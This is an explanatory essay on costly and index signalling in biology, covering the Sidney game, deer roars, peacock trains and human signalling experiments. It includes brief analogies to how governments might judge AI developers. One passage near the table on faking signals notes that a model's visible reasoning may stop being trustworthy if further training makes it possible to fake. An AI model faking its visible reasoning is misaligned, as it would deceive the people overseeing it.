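When need is rare, a donor without information would keep the resource, so a signal saves the few who badly need it and both brothers benefit. When need is common, the donor would give the resource even without a signal. The signal then prevents only a few unnecessary gifts, while nearly every signaller loses fitness by signalling.

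At 12%, signalling benefits the donor but harms the signaller. The reverse can also happen. If a needy signaller loses only 0.5 without the resource, and a fifth of signallers are needy, a donor without information never gives. Signalling then raises the signaller's fitness from 1.12 to 1.15 but lowers the donor's from 1.31 to about 1.30, because his stake in his brother means he shares the fitness lost in signalling.

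Some of the waste arises because the signal costs both types the same. If it cost a healthy signaller 0.25 and a needy one nothing, the donor in the original example would average 1.31, slightly more than he gets by always giving. The signaller would average 1.275, still less than 1.40. Even a free honest signal would leave him worse off, because it would reveal when he could manage without the resource.

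Like a higher schooling threshold in Spence's model, a higher signal cost can be just as stable. If the signal cost 0.7, the donor would average only 1.14, less than if he never gave anything.

Neither brother gains by abandoning the arrangement alone, even though it harms them both. If the donor waits for a signal, a needy signaller who stays silent gets 0.60 instead of 1.15. If the donor starts giving every time while needy signallers still send the costly signal, his average falls from 1.25 to about 1.24. Bergstrom and Lachmann compare this to a coordination game, in which both players would have to switch together. The signaller cannot announce that he has given up signalling, because a donor who expects signals takes silence as a sign of health.

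An honest signal can therefore be stable without being worth having. Its value depends on what the receiver would have done without it. Signalling could also leave all the workers in Spence's job market worse off, but there the employer's information changed only who was paid what. In the Sidney game the information prevents real waste, and signalling can still waste more than it saves. An AI developer's costly proof of care could fail to be worthwhile for the same reason, if governments would usually have made the same decision without it.

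### When need varies by degree

In 1992 Johnstone and Grafen extended the game to cover every degree of need. Each player's fitness without the resource is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the other player does not know it. The signaller can choose a signal of any strength, and in the honest equilibrium each degree of need has its own signal.

Let x be the signaller's fitness without the resource and y the donor's. A donor who knows x should give if y + k > 1 + kx. As in Grafen's model of advertising, the signal's cost has to rise fast enough that nobody gains by exaggerating slightly. A signaller with x = 1 has nothing to gain from the resource and pays nothing. Adding up the required increases from there gives the cheapest honest cost:

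c(x) = ½k(1 − k²)(1 − x)²

For full siblings, this is about 0.19 if the signaller is sure to die without the resource and 0.05 if it has an even chance of dying.

If nobody signals, the donor has to guess. His best guess treats every signaller as average, with x = ½, so he gives if his own fitness without the resource would be above 1 − k/2. Bergstrom and Lachmann compared the two outcomes:

| | Costly signalling | Guessing |
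|---|---|---|
| Signaller's inclusive fitness | ½ + 7k/6 | ½ + 5k/4 − k³/8 |
| Donor's inclusive fitness | 1 + k/2 + k⁴/6 | 1 + k/2 + k²/8 |

The signaller does worse with costly signalling when the relatedness k between the two is below about 0.816 (k² < 2/3), and the donor does worse when k is below about 0.866 (k² < 3/4). Both therefore lose by signalling when k is below 0.816, as it is for full siblings and for parents and their young. Between the two thresholds, the signaller does better with signalling, but the donor does better by guessing.

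These thresholds assume that all degrees of need are equally common. Bergstrom and Lachmann also derived the signal cost for other distributions, and found that it depends on how the donors' condition varies but not on how common each type of signaller is. Even a very rare type can therefore raise the cost of signalling for everyone else.

### Free signals that carry less information

*Signalling among Relatives II. Beyond the Tower of Babel* (Lachmann and Bergstrom, 1998) illustrates the problem with two equally common types of signaller. Without the resource, a desperate signaller has a fitness of 0.3 and a needy one 0.6. Half the donors would be left with 0.7 after giving, and they should give only to the desperate. The other half would be left with 0.9 and should give to both types. If k is 0.5, a desperate signaller has to lose 0.125 in fitness to prove its state, while a needy one loses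 nothing.

Now suppose a single healthy signaller, with a fitness of 0.9 without the resource, joins the population. To prevent it from passing as needy, the signal cost would have to be 0.025 for every needy signaller and rise to 0.15 for every desperate one. Letting the newcomer pass as needy would do much less harm. A donor would occasionally give the resource to an animal that barely needs it, but nobody else's signal costs would rise.

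Arrangements like this can be stable. Lachmann and Bergstrom proved that signallers in different states can share a signal as long as each group covers an unbroken range of need, so the desperate and the healthy cannot share one signal while those in between use another. Receivers learn less than they would if each state had its own signal, but what they learn is still true.

In Johnstone and Grafen's version of the game, one way of dividing signallers into two groups needs no signal cost. For full siblings, signallers with a fitness below about 0.93 ask for the resource, and those above it do not. A signaller at 0.95 has no reason to lie, because the resource would add only 0.05 to its own fitness. The donors who would give only if it asked would lose 0.14 on average, which is a loss of 0.07 to the signaller after weighting by relatedness. A signaller at 0.90 would gain 0.10, so it does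 better to ask.

The table compares this arrangement with the alternatives for full siblings.

| Outcome | Signaller | Donor |
|---|---|---|
| Donor never gives | 1.000 | 1.250 |
| Costly signals reveal the exact degree of need | 1.083 | 1.260 |
| No signals, donor guesses | 1.109 | 1.281 |
| Free signals divide signallers into two groups | 1.117 | 1.283 |

Both siblings do better with crude information from a cost-free signal than with exact information from a signal costly enough to be honest. The crude information is only slightly better than guessing, so most of its advantage over costly signals comes from avoiding their cost. As in Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk, rough statements can be believable where precise ones would not be.

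Bergstrom and Lachmann (1998), in *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, showed that signals in the Sidney game can be honest without reducing the signaller's chance of survival. This holds under very general conditions, and everyone does better with these signals than with the alternatives biologists had previously studied. Some researchers had doubted that signalling theory could explain nestlings' begging, because begging seemed to use little energy. Bergstrom and Lachmann replied that the theory allows for such signals.

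Other dividing lines do require a cost. If the line for full siblings is at 0.5, a request has to cost about 0.09, or some signallers above the line would ask too. The required cost falls to 0.06 if donors misread one signal in ten, because a request is then less likely to change what the donor does. If the line is above 0.93, not asking has to be costly, or some signallers just below the line would also decline to ask.

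A cost can be necessary even when k is 1 and the two parties have identical interests. Suppose the line is at 0.9 and a signaller is at 0.8. If it asks, the donor treats it as an average member of the group that asks, at 0.45. If it declines, the donor takes it to be at 0.95, which is closer to the truth. Lachmann and Bergstrom call declining in this case a "white lie" that would benefit both parties, and only a cost on declining would stop the signaller telling it. They suggest that cells in the same body might use costly signals for this reason, if only a few signals are available and those happen to be costly to produce.

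### Which outcome evolution reaches

Since the game has several equilibria, finding one does not show that a population will reach it. In *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, Huttegger and Zollman discuss their 2010 study, which modelled how populations change over time. It used the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy spreads if it does better than the population average. Even when a parent and child had conflicting interests and honest signalling was the only equilibrium in which each would lose by changing strategy, populations were more likely to end up with no communication. In some cases, fewer than 20% of random starting populations evolved honest signalling.

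The first example in this section, with brothers who are needy half the time, shows why honest signalling can have trouble getting started. Suppose some donors always give and the rest give only in response to a signal, while some signallers signal when needy and the rest never do. A needy signaller gains by signalling only if more than 31% of donors wait for a signal. A donor gains by waiting only if more than 90% of signallers would signal when needy, because he loses ten times as much by refusing a needy brother who stays silent as he gains by refusing a healthy one. A population below both thresholds will move further from honest signalling, even though honest signalling would be stable if the population reached it.

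Huttegger and Zollman found that populations could fail to develop signalling even when the parent and child were clones and so had no conflict of interest. Failure was most common when the child was almost always or hardly ever needy. A parent who ignores signals is usually right in those conditions, so there is little pressure to start responding to them.

They also found a hybrid equilibrium, of the kind Kane and Zollman later studied, when the signal's cost was below the level needed for full honesty but not too far below it. Huttegger and Zollman argue that Maynard Smith's model explains why honest signalling would persist but makes its origin mysterious. Bergstrom, quoted in Scientific American, makes a similar point that a strategy can be stable even if evolution cannot reach it.

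Real populations do not start from random mixtures of strategies, so the percentages do not estimate how often animals evolve honest signals. If hungry chicks already made more noise than full ones, parents could have learned something from the noise before any chick made it to get fed. Honest signalling would then have a better start than it has in a random mixture. But the explanation has to include such a history, because the equilibrium does not show how a population reached it.

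In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) had pairs of computer programs learn the game by trial and error. Each pair played 500 rounds, and the signaller could stay silent or send a weak or a strong signal. When the donor lost 0.8 by giving and k was 0.5, 97% of runs ended with a donor that always kept the resource, and 83% with a signaller that never signalled. When the donor lost only 0.1 and k was 0.8, 95% of runs ended with a donor that always gave, but only 46% with a signaller that never signalled, although this was still the signallers' most common strategy.

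Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's experiment cannot establish their conclusion that the game provides no incentive for honest signalling. In any one run the signaller was either always needy or always healthy, so the donor had nothing to learn from a signal. In their mathematical argument, they compare signalling with silence while holding the donor's response fixed, but the reason to signal is to change that response. In the earlier example, a needy brother gets 1.15 by signalling to a donor who waits for a signal, and 0.60 by staying silent.

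## Index signals, which a low-quality signaller cannot produce

A healthy brother in the Sidney game can always send the needy brother's signal, and he stays silent only if lying would not benefit him. Other signals seem impossible for a low-quality signaller to send. When two funnel-web spiders dispute a web, each plucks the threads, and the larger spider makes them vibrate more. Fraser (2011) reports in *Costly signalling theories* that a spider withdraws without a fight if its rival is more than 10% bigger. Plucking takes very little energy, but a small spider cannot make the web move as a large one does.

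Maynard Smith and David Harper called such signals indices in a 1995 paper. Their 2003 book *Animal Signals* defined an index as a signal that cannot be faked because its intensity is causally related to the quality it indicates. Enquist had already described the idea in 1985, when he distinguished signals that vary with animals' performance from those that vary with their choices. Penn and Számadó note that his examples of performance were the calls of toads and stags, which indicate body size.

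Biologists had also called these signals "revealing handicaps". According to Számadó and colleagues, renaming them "indices" turned them from a version of the handicap principle into an alternative to it. The old label was ambiguous, since Fraser applies it to displays that a weak animal could match but would lose by matching. Maynard Smith thought the distinction between such displays and indices was the one "that most needs making". In a letter of September 2000, reproduced in Hasson's *Debating about Animal Signals & Communication*, he says that animals cannot fake an index, whereas they refrain from faking a handicap, at least in Grafen's version, because it would cost too much.

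### Why an index needs no handicap

The difference between an index and a costly signal matters most when the stakes change. Suppose a false signal costs a low-quality signaller 12 and being believed is worth 10. Low-quality signallers stay honest, but they start to lie if the value of being believed rises to 15. A small spider cannot shake the web like a large one at either value, so no cost is needed to deter it from faking its size.

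An index can still take a lot of energy to produce, as a stag's roar does, but Fraser argues that this energy use does not explain why a deep roar indicates a large stag. Even if roaring took no effort, small stags would still have throats too short to produce a deep roar.

Even a fairly small animal can gain from a signal that reveals its size, because rivals may assume that a silent animal is smaller still. Suppose spiders come in five equally common sizes, numbered 1 to 5, and rivals at first treat a spider that doesn't pluck as size 3, the average. Spiders of sizes 4 and 5 then gain by plucking. Once they do, the silent spiders average 2, so spiders of size 3 gain by plucking too. That lowers the silent average to 1.5, so spiders of size 2 also gain by plucking. Only the smallest have nothing to gain. The argument holds only if plucking takes little effort and rivals know that any spider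 could have plucked.

### The red deer's roar

The standard example of an index is the roar of a red deer stag. The stag's vocal folds produce the sound and set its pitch. The air in his vocal tract, the tube from the larynx to the mouth, then resonates at certain frequencies, called formants. In a uniform tube that is closed at the larynx and open at the mouth, the spacing between formants is

ΔF = c/2L

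where c is the speed of sound and L is the length of the tube. If c is 350 metres per second, a tube of 50 centimetres has formants 350 hertz apart, and a tube of 70 centimetres has formants 250 hertz apart.

The vocal tract generally grows in proportion to the rest of the body. The review *Formant analysis of vertebrate vocalizations* therefore ranks formant spacing among the most reliable acoustic guides to an animal's size. In red deer, Reby and McComb's *Anatomical constraints generate honesty* found cues to a stag's age and weight in his roar. Pitch is a poorer guide. Male koalas have an extra set of vocal folds outside the larynx which, according to *Volitional exaggeration of body size through fundamental and formant frequency modulation*, let them call at a pitch typical of an animal as large as an elephant.

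When researchers played altered roars to deer, stags reacted more strongly to roars with lower formants, which indicate a larger rival. In *Do Red Deer Stags (Cervus elaphus) Use Roar Fundamental Frequency (F0)*, changing the pitch did not affect how stags called, approached or looked towards the sound, although the experiment used few stags and could have missed a small effect.

The evidence on females is less clear. The University of Sussex (2007) announced an experiment in which ovulating hinds preferred roars that simulated larger males. But Charlton, McComb and Reby, in *Free-ranging red deer hinds show greater attentiveness to roars with formant frequencies*, found that hinds looked sooner and longer when a roar simulated a male who was not fully grown. The results need not conflict, since a hind may look at a loudspeaker for reasons other than wanting to mate. How stags respond to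 rivals is stronger evidence that the roar signals size.

Red deer stags also exaggerate their size by pulling the larynx down as far as the breastbone during an intense roar, which lengthens the vocal tract and lowers the formants. Fitch, in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution*, recalls the surprise of discovering with Reby in 2001 that some deer have a permanently low larynx, which scientists had believed unique to humans and had explained as an adaptation for speech.

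*Intrasexual selection drives sensitivity to pitch, formants and duration* reports that bucks of the related fallow deer lengthen their vocal tracts by an average of 52% when they groan. The table applies that figure to two imaginary males.

| | Tract at rest | Formant spacing at rest | Tract with larynx lowered | Formant spacing with larynx lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small male | 45 cm | 389 Hz | 68 cm | 256 Hz |
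| Large male | 50 cm | 350 Hz | 76 cm | 230 Hz |

A small male who lowers his larynx sounds larger than a large male who doesn't, but the large male sounds larger again if he lowers his too. In his letter, Maynard Smith attributes this point to Hasson, who held that a trick such as lowering the larynx or arching the back is unreliable when it first appears but soon spreads to every animal, after which the signal reflects size again. In fallow deer, the lowest formants a buck can reach with his larynx fully lowered still accurately indicate his size.

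### A limit that selection has moved

The low larynx suggests that the roar's limit has shifted. *The evolution of acoustic size exaggeration in terrestrial mammals* (Charlton and Reby, 2016) looked for the same pattern across 72 species, with data on formants for 35 of them. Males' formants were lower than their body size predicted in species where males are much larger than females, which suggests strong selection for large males. Pitch showed no such significant relationship. Formants were higher in species whose males have large testes for their size. Much of the competition in those species is between sperm after mating, so a male probably gains less by sounding large.

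Yet size still shows in the calls of species that exaggerate. Body mass accounted for 79% of the variation in formant spacing among species with no special means of lowering their formants, and for 58% among species with such means, which followed a separate, lower line. Charlton and Reby suggest that the exaggerators escaped one anatomical constraint and then met another, such as the breastbone. (These percentages compare species of very different sizes, so they do not indicate how well a stag can judge a rival of nearly his own weight.)

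The breastbone is therefore better understood as the point where exaggeration has stopped for now. Chisausky and colleagues point out that a stag could also deepen his roar by growing a disproportionately long neck, which would not make him a better fighter. They think such a neck would probably harm him more than the deeper roar would help him. In their view, most supposed indices can be faked, and the cost of cheating keeps them honest, as it does with other signals.

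### From cue to handicap

Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018), in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, modelled what happens when receivers start to use a trait that already varies with quality. Suppose that the best tail length for flight is longer in better males, as among barn swallows. Before females pay attention to tails, each male grows the length that suits his flight, and his tail is only a cue. Once females begin to prefer long tails, a male gains by growing his slightly past that length, because the small excess hardly harms his flight. As longer tails spread, females adjust their expectations, and better males have to exaggerate further to stand out from the males just below them in quality.

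In the model, a male's fitness is

w = exp(λp) × exp(−(a − n(q))²/2σ²)

Here a is the length of his tail, q is his quality, p is the quality females perceive, and n(q) is his best length for flying, which rises by β for each unit of quality. λ measures how much the females' opinion matters, and a larger σ means he can depart further from his best length before he suffers much.

Let g be the amount by which a male's tail exceeds his best length for flying. Grafen's break-even rule implies that a male who is one unit better must grow about λσ²/g more tail. Of that increase, β is only what suits his flight, so exaggeration keeps growing with quality as long as λσ²/g is larger than β. The worst male doesn't exaggerate at all, and among better and better males g approaches

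g = λσ²/β

The table shows the losses for males well above the worst, with λ and σ both set to 1. An honest male's loss is how much worse off he is than he would be with the same reputation and the tail that suits his flight. A cheat's loss is net of the benefit he gets from passing for a male one unit better.

| Slope β | Exaggeration g | Fitness an honest male loses | Fitness a cheat loses overall |
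|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 86% | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 12% | 86% |

If the slope is steep, a poor male who copied a good male's tail would fly very badly, so good males hardly need to exaggerate. If it is very steep, or if any departure from the best length is very harmful, the signal is almost the same as the original cue and does the male almost no harm. With a shallow slope, copying is easy at first, and good males end up with extravagant tails. Biernaskie and colleagues hypothesize that barn swallows' tails began with a steep slope and peacocks' tails with a shallow one, and they propose testing this by comparing slopes in living species.

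The model works only if the tail length best suited to everyday life already increases with a male's quality, and males benefit from exaggerating it. Females must perceive tails without error and gain enough from choosing to make it worthwhile. The cost of exaggeration must also keep rising up to the longest tail that any male needs. If tails reach a maximum length before that, females cannot tell the best males apart, and the honest equilibrium breaks down.

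Their view of indices follows from their earlier paper, from 2014, in which they argued that selection favours a causal link between quality and signal because it saves animals from the cost of dishonesty. On this view, an index is one mechanism for producing an honest signal, which may or may not be costly.

The comparison of mammals fits this account better than it fits a fixed anatomical limit. In the model, exaggeration increases with λ, the value of a good reputation, and mammals' formants are lowest for their size where males seem to gain most by being large. If anatomy alone determined the roar, how much males gain by being large would make no difference to it. But the model does not let the slope β evolve, so it cannot explain why quality and the trait stay linked.

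### Signals that are hard to fake, but not impossible

Standard models either let every signaller send a signal at some cost or prevent low-quality signallers from sending it at all. *The Handicap Principle Is an Artifact* (Huttegger, Bruner and Zollman, 2015) argues that this division comes from the models and not from nature.

Some signals lie between the two. Suppose 30 of every 100 signallers are high types, who can always produce the signal, while a low type who tries succeeds one time in five. If trying is free, all 70 low types try and 14 succeed. Receivers then see 44 signals, 30 of them from high types. The signal is useful because it raises the chance that a signaller is a high type from 30% to 68%, even though it is free and some low types fake it.

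Cost and difficulty can also substitute for each other. If being believed is worth 10 and a low type's attempts succeed one time in five, each attempt is worth 2 to it on average, so any cost above 2 deters low types. If every attempt succeeded, the cost would have to be above 10.

Huttegger, Bruner and Zollman conclude that cost is one of several factors that prevent deception, and "probably not the most important". The example supports the claim that cost is only one factor. How important it is compared with the others depends on how hard real signals are to fake and what faking them costs, which biologists would have to measure case by case.

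### Whether a constraint explains honesty

Számadó and colleagues object that an index is only a proximate explanation, which describes how a body works. An ultimate explanation would explain why selection produced and kept that arrangement. Even if stags cannot fake a deep roar today, biologists still have to explain how the constraint evolved and why no mutant has escaped it. Számadó and colleagues add that supposed constraints remain untested, and that it is hard to tell an animal that cannot cheat from one that would lose by cheating. In their view, the roar may be honest because of trade-offs in how stags use their resources.

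The low larynx supports this objection, since it shows that deer escaped an earlier constraint. But the same demand applies to explanations based on cost. If a long tail harms a weak peacock more than a strong one, that difference is also a fact about their bodies and has its own evolutionary history.

The formants of a stag's roar indicate the length of his vocal tract, which indicates his body size, which indicates his fighting ability, the quality rivals care about. Physics fixes the first connection, so no mutation can change it. Stags could in principle evolve in ways that break either of the other two.

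Chisausky and colleagues count a signal as a true index only if it displays the relevant quality directly. An intricate dance proves that a bird is agile, but not that it is good at finding food, because the bird may have developed its agility at the expense of its eyesight. Weapons can also be direct displays. In the model in *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability*, an honest signal is also a weapon, so an animal with a larger one is better armed as well as more impressive. Honest signals in that model grew larger than dishonest ones, so a direct link to quality does not keep a signal small.

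The best defence of the wider category is that receivers assess individuals as they are now. A stag deciding whether to fight needs to know what his rival can do now, and the rival cannot grow a longer neck before the fight. Over many generations, whether longer necks evolve may depend on their benefits and costs, as the critics say. Fraser is therefore right to distinguish constraint from cost when explaining what an individual does, even if costs explain why the constraint has lasted.

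A receiver can ask what a low-quality signaller would need in order to fake the signal, and whether the signaller would still be low-quality after acquiring it.

| Signal | What it indicates | What a low type would need | Still a low type? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaking a web | Weight | More weight | No |
| Intricate dance | Agility | More agility | No |
| Intricate dance | Skill at finding food | More agility | Yes |
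| Deep roar | Body size | A lower larynx or a longer neck | Yes |

If the answer in the last column is yes, the receiver also needs to know how much time and other resources the change would take, and how much the low-quality signaller would gain from it. A stag can rely on a rival's roar for one season because necks change slowly. An AI developer's hardware or cryptographic proof, or a model's visible reasoning, may deserve trust for a shorter time if a new technique or another round of training could make it possible to fake.

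## Measurements in animals and signalling experiments with people

To learn what keeps a signal honest, biologists have to make low-quality animals signal more than they naturally would, then measure how much signalling harms and benefits both these animals and high-quality ones. If they measured only the harm to high-quality animals, they couldn't tell whether low-quality animals stay honest because signalling harms them more, because it benefits them less, or because they can't produce the signal.

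Few studies measure all four quantities. Számadó and colleagues also object to the common practice of using energy or hormones as a stand-in for fitness. An animal that burns more energy while displaying may eat more to make up for it and leave just as many offspring.

### Tails and trains

Male long-tailed widowbirds have tails about half a metre long, which they display in slow flights over their territories in the Kenyan highlands. *Female choice selects for extreme tail length in a widowbird* (Andersson, 1982) reports an experiment that altered these tails to see how females would respond. *Sexual Selection*, a 1988 essay by Paul Ehrlich, David Dobkin and Darryl Wheye, describes the design. Andersson caught nine groups of four matched males. In each group he cut one male's tail about 15 centimetres from the base and glued the feathers to another male, making the second male's tail about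 25 centimetres longer. The other two were controls. One had his tail cut and glued back at almost its old length, and the other received only an identifying band.

Andersson then counted the nests with eggs or young in each territory. The four groups of males had similar numbers of nests before the experiment. Afterwards, males with lengthened tails gained the most new nests and males with shortened tails the fewest. Males with shortened tails held their territories as long as the others did, so long tails seem to matter more for attracting females than for keeping rivals away.

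Because Andersson assigned the tails at random, the males with lengthened tails were no better than the rest, but females preferred them despite the false signal. The experiment shows what a male could gain by exaggerating, but not what stops males from growing longer tails on their own, because it did not compare how much the extra length handicapped strong and weak males. When asked in an interview what caveats a student should bear in mind, Andersson mentioned that there were no DNA methods then to establish who had fathered the chicks, and that such a brief experiment could not show why females prefer long tails (Sridhar 2017, *Revisiting Andersson 1982*).

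Long-tailed males in the widowbird experiment got more matings, as every theory in the dispute predicts, so this result doesn't contradict the handicap principle. Számadó and colleagues think it does, because long tails turned out to be a beneficial investment rather than a waste. But Zahavi also expected females to prefer males with large ornaments, since otherwise no male would benefit from having one.

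Mather and Robertson took the opposite approach with bobolinks, North American songbirds that court in flight. They clipped some males' wings to make flying harder, then let each male display as much as he would. Clipped males made shorter displays and acquired fewer mates. Among the birds generally, males in better condition displayed for longer, and males that displayed for longer raised more young. The display therefore depends on a male's ability to fly, as an honest signal of that ability should. But the result doesn't show whether clipped males displayed less because they were unable to do more or because doing more would have exhausted them.

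Zahavi's example was the peacock's train, which he thought might slow a male's escape. Graham Askew of the University of Leeds tested this by filming five males as they took off with their trains intact, and again after the team had, according to ZME Science, cropped the trains to mimic the annual moult. The train roughly doubled drag but made little difference to the power the bird needed for take-off. In the University of Leeds' *Peacock's train is not such a drag* (2014), Askew cautions that the train may still make flight less stable or running harder. Growing the train takes about 3% of a male's daily energy budget.

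Thavarajah, Tickle and colleagues (2016), in *The peacock train does not handicap cursorial locomotor performance*, had peacocks walk on a treadmill inside a box and calculated the energy the birds used from the oxygen they consumed and the carbon dioxide they produced. Ten males took part in May, when their trains were 1.5 metres long, and nine in November, when the new trains had barely begun to grow. The birds used less energy with full trains, and their stride did not change. At 0.75 metres per second, the fitted curves give about 4.2 watts per kilogram above resting level in May and 5.1 in November.

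A train is unlikely to make walking easier. Thavarajah and colleagues suggest that males may grow more muscle in the breeding season, perhaps because of higher testosterone. Their comparison therefore shows how a peacock fares with a train after any such change in his body. Askew's cropping experiment comes closer to measuring the effect of the train itself. Both results count against Zahavi's assumption that the train plainly hampers movement. But neither study compared males in good and poor condition or gave a longer train to a male in poor condition, so they do not show how much a longer train would burden a male that signalled better condition than he had.

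Predators might impose the cost instead. *How conspicuous are peacock eyespots and other colorful feathers* reviews the literature and reports no evidence that full trains put males at greater risk. In one feral population, the adult males that predators killed tended to have relatively small trains. Trains could still be harmful, since better males may survive well despite their longer trains, as in Grafen's worked example.

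### Chicks, spiders and wasps

Godfray's model of begging gave biologists a reason to look for a cost, and energy is one of the easier ones to measure. Penn and Számadó cite John McCarty's 1996 measurements of the energy nestling songbirds use in begging as part of the evidence against the idea that signals are very costly to produce. *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health*, as its title indicates, found no harm from extra begging. These results fit the models in which begging is honest at almost no cost. They don't rule out Godfray's version, because begging may be costly in other ways, such as by attracting predators. A more direct test would make well-fed chicks beg like hungry ones and compare the cost to them with the benefit of the extra food.

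Experiments on drumming wolf spiders come closer to a full test. Male *Hygrolycosa rubrofasciata* court by striking dry leaves with their abdomens, and females prefer males that drum more. The Finnish biologist Janne Kotiaho changed males' condition through their diet and got them to drum more by keeping a female nearby. He reported in 2000 that drumming cost males in poor condition more than it cost males in good condition. This supports Grafen's mechanism, a differential cost, more directly than any measurement of a peacock's train does.

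Paper wasps (*Polistes dominula*) seem to rely on punishment. They have black marks on yellow faces, and wasps with more broken-up marks tend to win fights. The pigment itself can hardly burden a wasp. In 2004 Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale painted wasps' faces, altering the marks on some, and staged contests between strangers. Winners were much more aggressive towards losers with altered marks than towards painted losers whose marks were unchanged. A false face therefore does a wasp little harm unless rivals detect it, as Lachmann and his co-authors argued for sparrows' bibs. The attacks show that cheats are punished, but whether punishment is what deters cheating also depends on how much a cheat would gain from rivals that didn't test it.

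### A signalling game in Budapest

In a signalling game played by people, the experimenter can set every cost and benefit. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (2022) reports such an experiment with 196 students at Corvinus University of Budapest. Szabolcs Számadó, Flóra Samu and Károly Takács wanted to separate two possible reasons for honesty: the amount an honest player pays for a signal, and the difference in its cost between high and low types.

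In each round, half the students were signallers and half were receivers. The computer assigned each signaller a high or low type, which the receiver could not see. The signaller sent one of two symbols, and the receiver then decided whether to hand over a resource. Signallers of either type earned 1,200 forints if they got the resource. Receivers earned 1,200 forints if they gave to a high type or refused a low one. Roles and partners changed every round, and each game lasted 20 rounds. The students saw neutral symbols and colours, with no mention of quality or honesty. They were paid a fixed fee plus their earnings from one randomly chosen round.

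The researchers created nine versions of the game by combining three levels of cost with three kinds of trade-off, and each group of students played three of the nine. At the three cost levels, the stronger symbol cost high types 100 forints, cost them nothing, or earned them 100. In the three trade-offs, the extra cost of sending the stronger symbol instead of the weaker one was zero for everyone, 1,500 forints for everyone, or 1,500 for low types and 200 for high types. In the last case, if the receiver believed the stronger symbol, a low type who sent it would still lose 300 forints, while a high type would gain 1,000.

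| | No extra cost | Equal extra cost | Extra cost depends on type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost to a low type (forints) | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Extra cost to a high type (forints) | 0 | 1,500 | 200 |
| Signals that matched the sender's type | 49% | 56% | 71% |
| Responses that followed the signal | 50% | 51% | 66% |
| Correct decisions by receivers | 48% | 52% | 58% |

Senders were more honest when the extra cost of the stronger symbol depended on their type, and receivers did better than chance only under that condition. The amount that high types paid for the stronger symbol made no significant difference. Signals matched the sender's type 60% of the time when high types paid for the symbol, 57% when it was free, and 59% when it earned them money. Honesty was highest in one of the versions that paid high types to send the stronger symbol.

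Even in the best versions, signalling was far from fully honest. By the last rounds, about 65% of high types sent the stronger symbol, and over 90% of low types sent the weaker one. Receivers also trusted the signals too little. In the type-dependent versions, a receiver who followed every signal would have been right 71% of the time, but the actual receivers were right 58% of the time.

Players also tried to communicate when they had no incentive to. When the stronger symbol cost both types an extra 1,500 forints, more than the resource was worth, nobody should have sent it. High types still sent it more often than low types, and receivers rewarded it with the resource 79% of the time. When the symbols cost the same, groups developed loose conventions about which one meant a high type, with half settling on each symbol. The researchers suggest that changing roles gave everyone an interest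 in honesty, or that some people prefer to tell the truth.

The result is strong evidence against the claim that an honest signal must have a net cost to its sender, but weaker evidence against more careful versions of the handicap principle. The payment to high types varied only from −100 to 100 forints, which is small compared with the prize of 1,200. In one version, which the researchers expected to be honest under the handicap principle, high types paid 100 forints whichever symbol they sent, so the payment gave nobody a reason to choose one symbol over the other.

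High types also made a sacrifice in every version where the extra cost depended on type. When the stronger symbol earned them 100 forints, the weaker one would have earned them 300, so an honest high type gave up 200 to be believed. Whether the signal is profitable or costly depends on the comparison, as with the barn swallow's tail. A loss of 1,500 forints for a prize of 1,200 stopped low types, as Grafen's condition would also predict.

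The experiment also could not show which signals outside the laboratory have this structure, since the researchers designed the signals to have it. It tested only differences in cost, because the resource was worth the same to both types. It shows that people can move towards an honest equilibrium in 20 rounds when they can see each signal's cost on a screen.

### Punishing wrongdoers as a signal of trustworthiness

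A computer assigned the Budapest students their high or low types, whereas people bring their own trustworthiness to an experiment. Trustworthiness is also closer to what a government wants to know about an AI developer. In *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) propose that people reveal it when they pay to punish someone who has wronged a stranger.

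In Jordan and colleagues' model, some signallers gain most by cooperating with a partner who trusts them, and others by exploiting that partner. A receiver has to decide whether to accept a signaller as a partner without being able to see which kind they are. Signallers who punish a wrongdoer sometimes lose less by it than they would gain from being accepted, and sometimes lose more. The model's central assumption is that trustworthy people more often lose less than they would gain. Victims and institutions may reward someone who deters harm, and Jordan and colleagues argue that such rewards are worth more to people who already benefit from being trustworthy. Trustworthy people also tend to have more partners, who can protect them if the wrongdoer retaliates.

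Suppose that half of all signallers are trustworthy, and that a receiver gains 1 by accepting a trustworthy partner and loses 2 by accepting an exploitative one. Without a signal, the receiver should refuse everybody. Suppose also that punishing requires little sacrifice from 40% of trustworthy signallers and 10% of exploitative ones, and that these are the people who punish. Four out of five punishers are then trustworthy, so accepting a punisher gains the receiver 0.4 on average. Only two in five non-punishers are trustworthy, so the receiver should still refuse them.

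Punishment can become useless as a signal when a better one is available. Suppose that signallers can also help a stranger at a cost to themselves, and that this cost is low for 80% of trustworthy signallers and 10% of exploitative ones. If the costs of helping and punishing vary independently, someone who punishes but doesn't help has only a 47% chance of being trustworthy, and the receiver should refuse them. Punishing is as costly as before, but the failure to help outweighs the evidence it provides. Similarly, an AI company that denounces a careless rival gives weaker evidence of its own care if it could also have taken expensive precautions and chose not to.

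Jordan and colleagues tested the model with 1,199 pairs of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the first stage, one person could share money with another, and an onlooker could pay to punish that person for refusing. The signaller played as the person who could share, as the onlooker, or once in each role with different people. In the second stage, the receiver chose how much money to send the signaller, the experimenters tripled it, and the signaller chose how much to return. Receivers could base their choice on what the signaller had done in the first stage, and signallers knew this.

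| | When it was the only signal | When both signals were available |
|---|---|---|
| Signallers who punished | 41% | 30% |
| Extra money receivers sent to punishers | 16 points | 4 points |
| Extra money punishers returned | 8 points | −0.3 points |
| Signallers who helped | 81% | 82% |
| Extra money receivers sent to helpers | 39 points | 37 points |
| Extra money helpers returned | 25 points | 22 points |

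(The points are percentage points, compared with people who did not punish or did not help. When both signals were available, the figures for each allow for the effect of the other.)

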